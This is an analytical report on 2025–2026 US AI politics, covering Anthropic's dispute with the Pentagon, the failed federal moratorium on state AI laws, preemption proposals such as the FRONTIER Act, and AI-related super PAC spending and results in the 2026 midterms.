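Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November. Lin's ruling blocked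 the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, while the appeals ruling kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a politically mixed set of outside groups that backed Anthropic in the Washington case. They include the liberal American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. Many of them were defending free speech or limits on government power, so their support is weak evidence of their views on AI safety laws. But it does show that some groups on the right were still willing to support Anthropic despite the "radical left" label.

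### What it cost in government and with the public

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The ban spread quickly through agencies that had no part in the dispute. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude the next day. The greater harm to AI safety efforts may be that other companies have seen what can happen to a supplier that insists on limits.

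Hostility to Anthropic varied within the government, however. By mid-April senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. In September Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael insisted the next day that the blacklisting still applied. Anthropic's founders and beliefs had not changed since February, but it now had a model that agencies badly wanted. Few safety groups have anything like that to offer, so they could find it harder to recover from the same accusations.

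Among the public, Anthropic didn't look partisan. The Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. In Axios (2026), Anthropic ranked 15th, and its score differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI ranked 68th, and Republicans scored it 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024. The average gap among the ten best-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to Axios' report on politically neutral brands (2026).

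John Gerzema, who runs the polling company, said that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had shifted to the right. This was probably because people had come to associate the industry with Trump, which fits the Pew finding that Democrats lost trust in AI companies while Republicans gained it. If so, a company can acquire a partisan image by getting close to a president, even if safety advocates do nothing to cause it.

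The poll can't show how the Pentagon dispute affected Anthropic's image, because Trump announced his ban on February 27, partway through the polling period of February 13 to March 3 (Axios, 2026). The poll had also never included Anthropic before (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier gap for comparison. Only people who said they knew a company could rate it, and Caltech researchers have found that awareness of AI companies differs by party.

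About 325 people rated each company, so the 1-point gap is also imprecise. Suppose 110 Republicans and 110 Democrats rated Anthropic, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 18 points. The margin of error on the gap would then be 1.96 × 18 × √(1/110 + 1/110), or about 5 points. If these assumptions are roughly right, Anthropic could have had a modest gap in either direction, but OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

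Even a 6-point gap would be small, given that critics in the White House had spent months calling Anthropic "woke". Most voters probably hadn't heard the accusation or didn't care. The ratings could have changed since the ban, the court cases and Anthropic's spending on the 2026 elections.

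## The fight over blocking state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have blocked states from regulating AI. The vote is the clearest legislative win so far for a cross-party coalition on AI, and it happened while Republicans controlled Congress. Blocking or overriding state laws with a federal measure is called preemption. Preemption matters a great deal to AI safety efforts because Congress has passed no AI safety law. A federal ban could stop California from enforcing SB 53, or New York from enforcing its RAISE Act, without replacing either law.

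### What the moratorium would have done

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote in May 2025. States could not have enforced laws aimed at AI, including laws they had already passed. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Congress normally preempts state rules by replacing them with a federal rule. Preempting them without a replacement was unprecedented, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* pointed out.

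Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025)).

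Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money.

| | House bill | Cruz's Senate version | Compromise of June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Penalty for a state that regulates AI | None needed, because the ban was direct | Loss of access to a $42 billion broadband fund, later only to a new $500 million AI fund | Loss of access to the $500 million fund |
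| Special exemption for children's safety and artists' voices | No | No | Yes, if the law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

Cruz's later version might not have hurt a large state much. Split evenly, the $500 million would have been $10 million a state, which California could have given up to keep a law it wanted. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the commerce secretary could use the text to take away all of a state's broadband funding, according to the committee.

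### Who opposed it, and why

Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists objections to blocking state AI laws from 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. State officials had a reason to object whatever they thought about AI, since Congress would take away their power to make laws about it.

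Musicians stood to lose Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects performers from AI imitations of their voice and image. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to save it. She had also spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill to protect children on social media. She and child-safety groups feared that the moratorium would stop states from acting while Congress delayed.

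The populist right saw the moratorium as a favour to companies it already disliked. On the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Davis also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and others (Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*). Democrats made much the same complaint about large technology companies. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, called the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people", according to the Dallas Express.

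Hardly any of the public argument was about catastrophic risk. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, and a road safety group also objected in defense of vehicle rules. According to PBS, even AI safety advocates called the moratorium a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability, an argument any critic of large companies could have made. Fear of a catastrophe may have motivated some opponents who didn't mention it, but Blackburn, whose vote mattered most, gave other reasons.

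### The deal that lasted a day

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced the five-year compromise. Blackburn dropped her plan to remove the moratorium and said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" (Axios (2025)).

The condition about burdens undid the deal. A law against AI copies of a singer's voice inevitably burdens companies whose systems make them, so a company could have argued in court that the exemption did not apply. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said the loophole left even the ELVIS Act exposed (Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*). Other advocacy groups attacked the same wording, and Bannon's allies pressed Blackburn from the right.

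On Monday night she withdrew, saying in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*). She then joined Cantwell and another Democrat, Ed Markey of Massachusetts, in an amendment to remove the whole moratorium. The Senate adopted it early on Tuesday morning.

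News From The States noted that the compromise would still have blocked state laws that regulate AI models themselves. A better-drafted exemption might therefore have satisfied Blackburn without protecting the laws that AI safety groups cared about most. Those groups probably did more good by finding the loophole in her exemption than they would have by warning her about biological weapons.

### How close the contest was

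Republicans held 53 Senate seats. A tied vote would have left the moratorium in the bill, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they needed four Republicans to join them. After Blackburn abandoned the deal, one reporter counted three likely Republican opponents. The amended moratorium had momentum before she backed out, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Davis said that Google and Meta had their amnesty "in the bag" at 10 a.m. the previous day. He had some reason to dramatize his victory, but the count of Republican senators supports his account.

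Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, senators gained nothing by defending it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The final vote is therefore a poor guide to how many senators would have accepted the moratorium if Blackburn had stuck to her deal. Republican leaders also had no votes to spare on the larger bill, which passed 51 to 50 with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so a few determined Republicans had unusual power.

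The Democrats could not have won alone, which is good evidence that AI safety efforts need support in both parties but weaker evidence that advocates have to change their image to get it. The governors, Bannon and Blackburn had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium, and nobody had to persuade them that AI safety groups were politically diverse. Trump also made opposition easier for Republicans by never saying anything specific about the ban (Axios, 2025).

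Allies need to agree on less to remove a clause than to pass a law. Someone who cares about songwriters and someone who fears a rogue AI can both vote against a clause without agreeing on anything else. To pass an ordinary bill, which needs 60 votes in the Senate, the same 47 Democrats would have needed 13 Republicans instead of four. All 60 would have had to accept one text, and the president would have had to sign it.

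Winning also hurt one of the partners. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the Kids Online Safety Act, because Republicans in both chambers now trusted her less.

### The president's order and the states' response

Three weeks after the Senate vote, Trump called for a single federal standard in a speech at an AI summit in Washington. In November 2025 he declared that the US "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 sets of state rules. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress were already trying to revive preemption. They mainly hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A letter to the leaders of both parties, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), opposed that plan and a related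 executive order the White House was preparing. Congress passed the defence bill without the moratorium.

This second failure is a useful test of party cues, because Republicans now knew what their president wanted and preemption still did not pass. But there was no separate vote on it, so nobody can say how many of the Republicans who had objected changed their minds.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one relied on lawsuits and money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main tools. The order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some of their federal broadband money. The funding restriction resembled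 the condition the Senate had rejected five months earlier. The order also called for a federal law that would replace state AI laws but leave child-safety rules alone.

Some Republican state leaders resisted anyway. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis argued that an executive order could not override state legislation, and proposed an AI "bill of rights" for the state's residents. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. The White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill, which did not pass that session. The Utah case is a reason not to read too much into the Senate vote, because it is easier for Republicans to defend a state's right to pass an AI safety law than to pass one over the objections of a president from their own party.

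Democratic states came under pressure too. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change, because Polis, a Democrat, had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

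In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. No court has ruled on the dispute.

### What each side wanted in exchange

In June 2026 the White House and Blackburn were discussing a deal in which she would accept some preemption of state AI laws. In return, the White House would support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised digital copies of people (Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026)). The talks proved difficult, partly because child-safety groups disliked overriding state laws and White House officials disagreed about how far preemption should go.

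Blackburn's position had changed little since 2025, when she said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. But the talks show how the 2025 coalition could break up. A federal law could give children's advocates and musicians what they want while blocking state rules on catastrophic risk.

Another proposed trade was federal safety rules in return for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and in June 2026 they published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Part of it became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight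 of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill covers only developers who train models above the computing threshold used in SB 53.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Regulate what happens once a model is in use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Put new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Apply general laws, protect minors, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI |
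| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones | Keep rules more protective than the federal ones |

Even this milder preemption drew objections. A safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). State lawmakers feared losing their powers again (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026)). Critics also argued that states were the first line of defence against chatbots that harm children, although the draft left states free to regulate models already in use (The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

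The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from regulating the three subjects that matter most to AI safety groups, while still letting them protect children. Whether this is a bad deal depends on the federal rules. National audits would be stricter than SB 53, which requires none, but the bill would have prevented states from requiring tougher audits later.

### Anthropic's draft bill

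On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

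AI safety advocates were among the angriest critics of Anthropic's bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they were under existing law. There is a reasonable case for making officials prove an imminent danger, especially after the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models that year. But the same rule would protect a reckless developer until the evidence was overwhelming, which could be too late.

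Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that anyone who circulates a bill is showing what they would settle for. Anthropic conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

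The quarrel undermines the suggestion in Sacks's accusations that Anthropic and the AI safety movement are a single lobby. It also shows that people with similar backgrounds and fears can disagree about preemption. A more politically mixed group of advocates would still have had to decide how much state power to give up in exchange for a federal law.

### Where preemption stands

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute blocked state AI laws in general. The executive order was still in force, the Federal Trade Commission's statement was only a proposal, and the FRONTIER Act had not become law. States had kept passing their own AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech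 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue, because the group assumes preemption would speed up AI adoption.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, despite spending by super PACs that favour preemption. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard could follow. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that Trump can veto any bill. A federal AI law therefore needs either the signature of a president who wants states to regulate AI less or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override his veto.

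Trahan's revision would make that signature harder to get. Her federal rules would set a minimum, called "floor preemption", so companies could still face stricter laws in California or New York, and the industry would gain much less from the bill. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law counts as more protective if it requires faster incident reports than the federal law but lighter audits. By late November, Trahan had published only a summary of the revision.

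## The 2026 midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the first general election in which AI investors, AI companies and their critics all spent heavily. Advocates of stricter AI rules followed two strategies. The Public First network, which Anthropic helped fund, backed sympathetic candidates in both parties so that AI safety would not seem to belong to one camp and would have defenders whichever party held power. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together tried to turn voters against politicians for benefiting from AI money. Nearly all their targets were Republicans, and the two groups were willing to look partisan if it won elections.

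### Who paid and what they wanted

All of these groups worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes how the network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's equivalent, by setting up separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

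Public First also has an arm for each party. It wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI and, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), thinks both parties have to treat the issue as their own. Its parent body, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving $20 million in July, on top of the $20 million it gave in February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

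Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance with backing from tech workers. Its donors include AI company employees, a teachers' union and a professors' union. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Gage puts both groups in a camp that objects more to who controls AI than to the technology and wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

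| Group | Main known sources of money | Spent on 2026 races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $37.6 million |
| Public First | Anthropic, its employees and undisclosed donors | $26.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, two unions and Democratic donors | Probably under $18 million combined |

The first figure is from Citation Needed and the second is from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026). Both draw on federal election filings. The two sides' spending was probably much closer than Gage's totals of $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for its opponents. The $27.9 million is exactly what PaidForPolitics lists as Leading the Future's spending in favour of candidates, so Gage probably left out the $8.2 million that the group spent against one candidate. Subtracting Public First's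 $26.8 million from Gage's $44.4 million leaves less than $18 million for Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and a few smaller groups.

The networks' own fundraising announcements are harder to confirm. By April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs reported raising only $80.8 million over the whole election cycle, and Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows $51.1 million in the lead committee's account at the end of March. The rest of the announced total may have been pledges, or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that keeps its donors secret.

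Public First is no more open about its donors. In June it said it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that only $20 million had come from Anthropic. The public doesn't know who gave the other $60 million. Public First Action provided about three-quarters of the money that the network's Democratic arm had raised by the end of September, as Transformer shows.

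This secrecy could matter if AI money does become a political liability. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter limits on election spending, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI donors, a total that includes both Anthropic's money and Andreessen's. If voters also don't distinguish between the two, the campaign by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could hurt candidates whom Public First supports.

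### The primaries

Both networks spent most of their money on primaries. PaidForPolitics found that Public First's two arms had spent $1.1 million, about 4% of their total, on general-election races that had a declared winner by mid-November. Public First's record in November is therefore weak evidence of what its money achieved.

More than half of its money went to one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had apparently wanted to deter other legislators from writing AI safety laws, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. *AI money finds resistance on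 the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) quoted an advocate who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and who thought the group knew it had not caused Bores's loss.

Outside the Bores race, Public First spent $11.8 million, about two-thirds of it ($7.9 million) through its Republican arm. Four of the Republicans it supported lost in November, but all four had first won the nomination from Republican primary voters, the people most likely to reject a candidate over ties to a company that Trump had called "radical left". Those voters probably never heard about the connection, since the super PAC that paid for the support is called Defending Our Values. This is consistent with the polls in which hardly anyone recognised EA or its funders.

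Doug Fiefia's win in Utah is better evidence, because he talked about AI openly. Fiefia, the Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his June race for the state Senate after criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. His win shows that a Republican can defy Trump on AI and still be elected, but one state race can't show how Republicans elsewhere would respond.

Some of the industry's advertising appealed to party loyalty instead of mentioning AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another advertisement promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's two arms spent money on both men. A network can win seats with such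 advertisements without persuading anyone about AI.

### Results in November

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Gage and White, 2026) gives results for the main races. Most of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, so AI groups spent far less than that.

| Race | What the AI groups did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 8 | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
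| Ohio 7, Pennsylvania 7, California 11 | Public First backed Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener (all D) | All three won |
| Alabama 2 | Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Texas 9, Texas 35 | Public First backed Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz (both R) | Both lost |
| Florida 25 | Public First backed Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
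| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 on Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1 | Leading the Future spent $590,000 on Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
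| Arizona 1, California 34 | Guardrails Alliance opposed Jay Feely (R) and Jimmy Gomez (D) | Both lost |
| Ohio Senate | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed Jon Husted (R) | Husted lost |
| Kansas Senate | Tomorrow Together opposed Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Four other House seats | Tomorrow Together opposed Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan (all R) | All four lost |

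Ricketts, the only Republican in the table who won, beat an independent, Dan Osborn. AI safety money contributed little to his win. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times what Public First had spent on Ricketts in his primary.

The Florida race best separates the effect of party from that of AI policy. The industry network backed the Democrat there and the safety network backed the Republican, the reverse of the usual pattern, and the Democrat still won. In Colorado, the safety network backed the Democrat, who also won.

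Leading the Future spent more on Graham in South Carolina than on any other general-election candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". PaidForPolitics lists only $2.3 million for Graham because it leaves out Building the Future, the network's pro-data-centre arm. Transformer shows that Building the Future spent all of its $2.5 million on her. A separate conservative pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa.

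### AI money in a Democratic year

Republicans lost almost every competitive race. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the party had lost at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1932. Gage puts Democratic gains in the House at more than 40 seats.

Groups that backed Republicans but had no particular interest in AI did just as badly. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general-election spending went toward supporting winners or opposing losers.

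| Group | Usually helps | Spent in decided races | Share that helped winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Republicans for Senate | $345.1 million | 3% |
| CLF | Republicans for House | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Democrats for Senate | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | Democrats for House | $275.8 million | 91% |
| Leading the Future's two main arms | Both parties | $6.8 million | 69% |
| Public First's two arms | Both parties | $1.1 million | 77% |

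Leading the Future's 69% looks respectable because it spent on many safe seats. Adding Building the Future's $2.5 million for Graham reduces the figure to about 50%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how Fairshake inflates its record the same way. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the best record, together winning 11 times in 11 attempts. But both opposed Husted, so they had ten different targets, nine of them Republicans. Suppose each of those nine already had a 90% chance of losing. If the races were independent, all nine would lose 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the time without any help from AI groups. The true figure would be higher, because a national swing tends to move every race in the same direction. The 90% is only an illustration, but it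 shows that a perfect record was not very surprising in such a year. Husted lost in Ohio despite more than $64 million in cryptocurrency money on his side, far more than any AI group spent.

Nobody appears to have compared the Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who did not. A reasonable comparison would measure how far each Republican candidate's vote share in 2026 fell below the party's share in that district in 2024. If the share fell by 9 points among Republicans with AI money and by 8 points among similar candidates without it, the money might have lowered their share by 1 point. Even that comparison could mislead, because super PACs choose whom to support and may favor or avoid candidates who are already in trouble.

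The results don't show that voters punished Republicans for taking AI money or that Public First was wrong to support them. A network that divides its money between the parties will always lose many of its races when one party wins heavily. Its strategy is supposed to work over several elections, as the party in power changes and laws need defenders in both parties.

### What voters said about AI

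In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a post-election survey by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's firm, AI was "literally the bottom option", with 1% of voters saying it had driven their choice (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both polls could be accurate. People can call any number of issues major factors if a pollster asks about each one, but few will choose AI if they have to name the issue that mattered most. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills could agree without having a view on advanced AI. Buchanan's result fits the earlier survey in which AI came 29th among the issues Americans cared about. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats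 win. It may have helped in particular places, but an issue that only 1% of voters put first can't explain a swing of this size.

When Buchanan asked respondents which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. AI regulation could therefore be popular with the voters who elected the new majority, even though few voted because of it.

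### Data centres on the ballot

The clearest cross-party result came in local votes on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. Mills counts 41 ballot measures, 40 of which went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

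Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. He compared places, not individual voters, and campaigners usually put a measure on the ballot where they already have local support. But a cause that appealed only to Democrats would have struggled to win in almost every place where it was on the ballot.

National polls show broad opposition to local AI data centres but show less about party differences. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. That total doesn't rule out a large partisan gap, because Republicans could make up most of the remaining 30%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) addresses party more directly. It covered an AP-NORC poll on AI's environmental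 impact, which found that Americans had grown more worried over the previous year.

Opposition to data centres overlaps only slightly with support for AI safety. Voters complained about power bills and water use, and people in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

Some participants also suspected that the data centres would expand surveillance. Banning a data centre in one town doesn't make a company test its models, and may only move the building elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating the votes as a national mandate, because some places want the investment. Still, the votes give local politicians in both parties a reason to stand up to AI companies.

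### Democratic advertising on technology companies

Democrats used this anger far more than Republicans did. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills, and an advertisement in North Carolina attacked Buckhout because an AI super PAC supported her.

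The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it had a reason to find many examples. Its listed search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "artificial intelligence". An advertisement about children on social media would therefore count, while one about AI weapons might not. But the search missed streaming television, so the true number of campaigns could be higher.

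The project puts spending on these advertisements at about $60 million "by some estimates". Outside groups spent $3.2 billion in the decided general-election races, so technology was a small part of what voters saw. The project also argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. That is good reason to think Democratic strategists expected the message to work, but the election can't confirm that it did, because Democrats were winning with other messages too.

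### Whether AI regulation became a Democratic cause

By November, most of the attacks on AI companies that voters heard from politicians probably came from Democrats. Such attacks could become a strong party cue. Merkley and Stecula linked Republican doubts about climate change to prominent Democrats' messages about it, though those doubts took years to grow.

The industry's allies also encouraged voters to associate AI regulation with the left. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement warning that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". Leading the Future spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $18.8 million supporting Republicans, but it spent all $8.2 million of its attack money against one Democrat, Bores.

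Voters had not clearly divided in the same way. The data-centre measures won in Republican areas, and pollsters still disagreed that autumn about which party voters preferred on AI. Democratic advertisements were mostly about bills, corruption and tax breaks. Anger at technology companies could become a Democratic issue while rules on testing dangerous models keep some Republican support, especially if those rules are about national security.

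The losses make a cross-party law harder to pass, because several Republicans who might have argued for AI safety in Congress will not be there. Those who will be there include Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. That is a fair description of Leading the Future's competitive races, but it leaves out Public First's own defeats, including one in its most expensive race. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". The defeats of its targets help it make that case to nervous politicians, who may react to the losses without asking what caused them.

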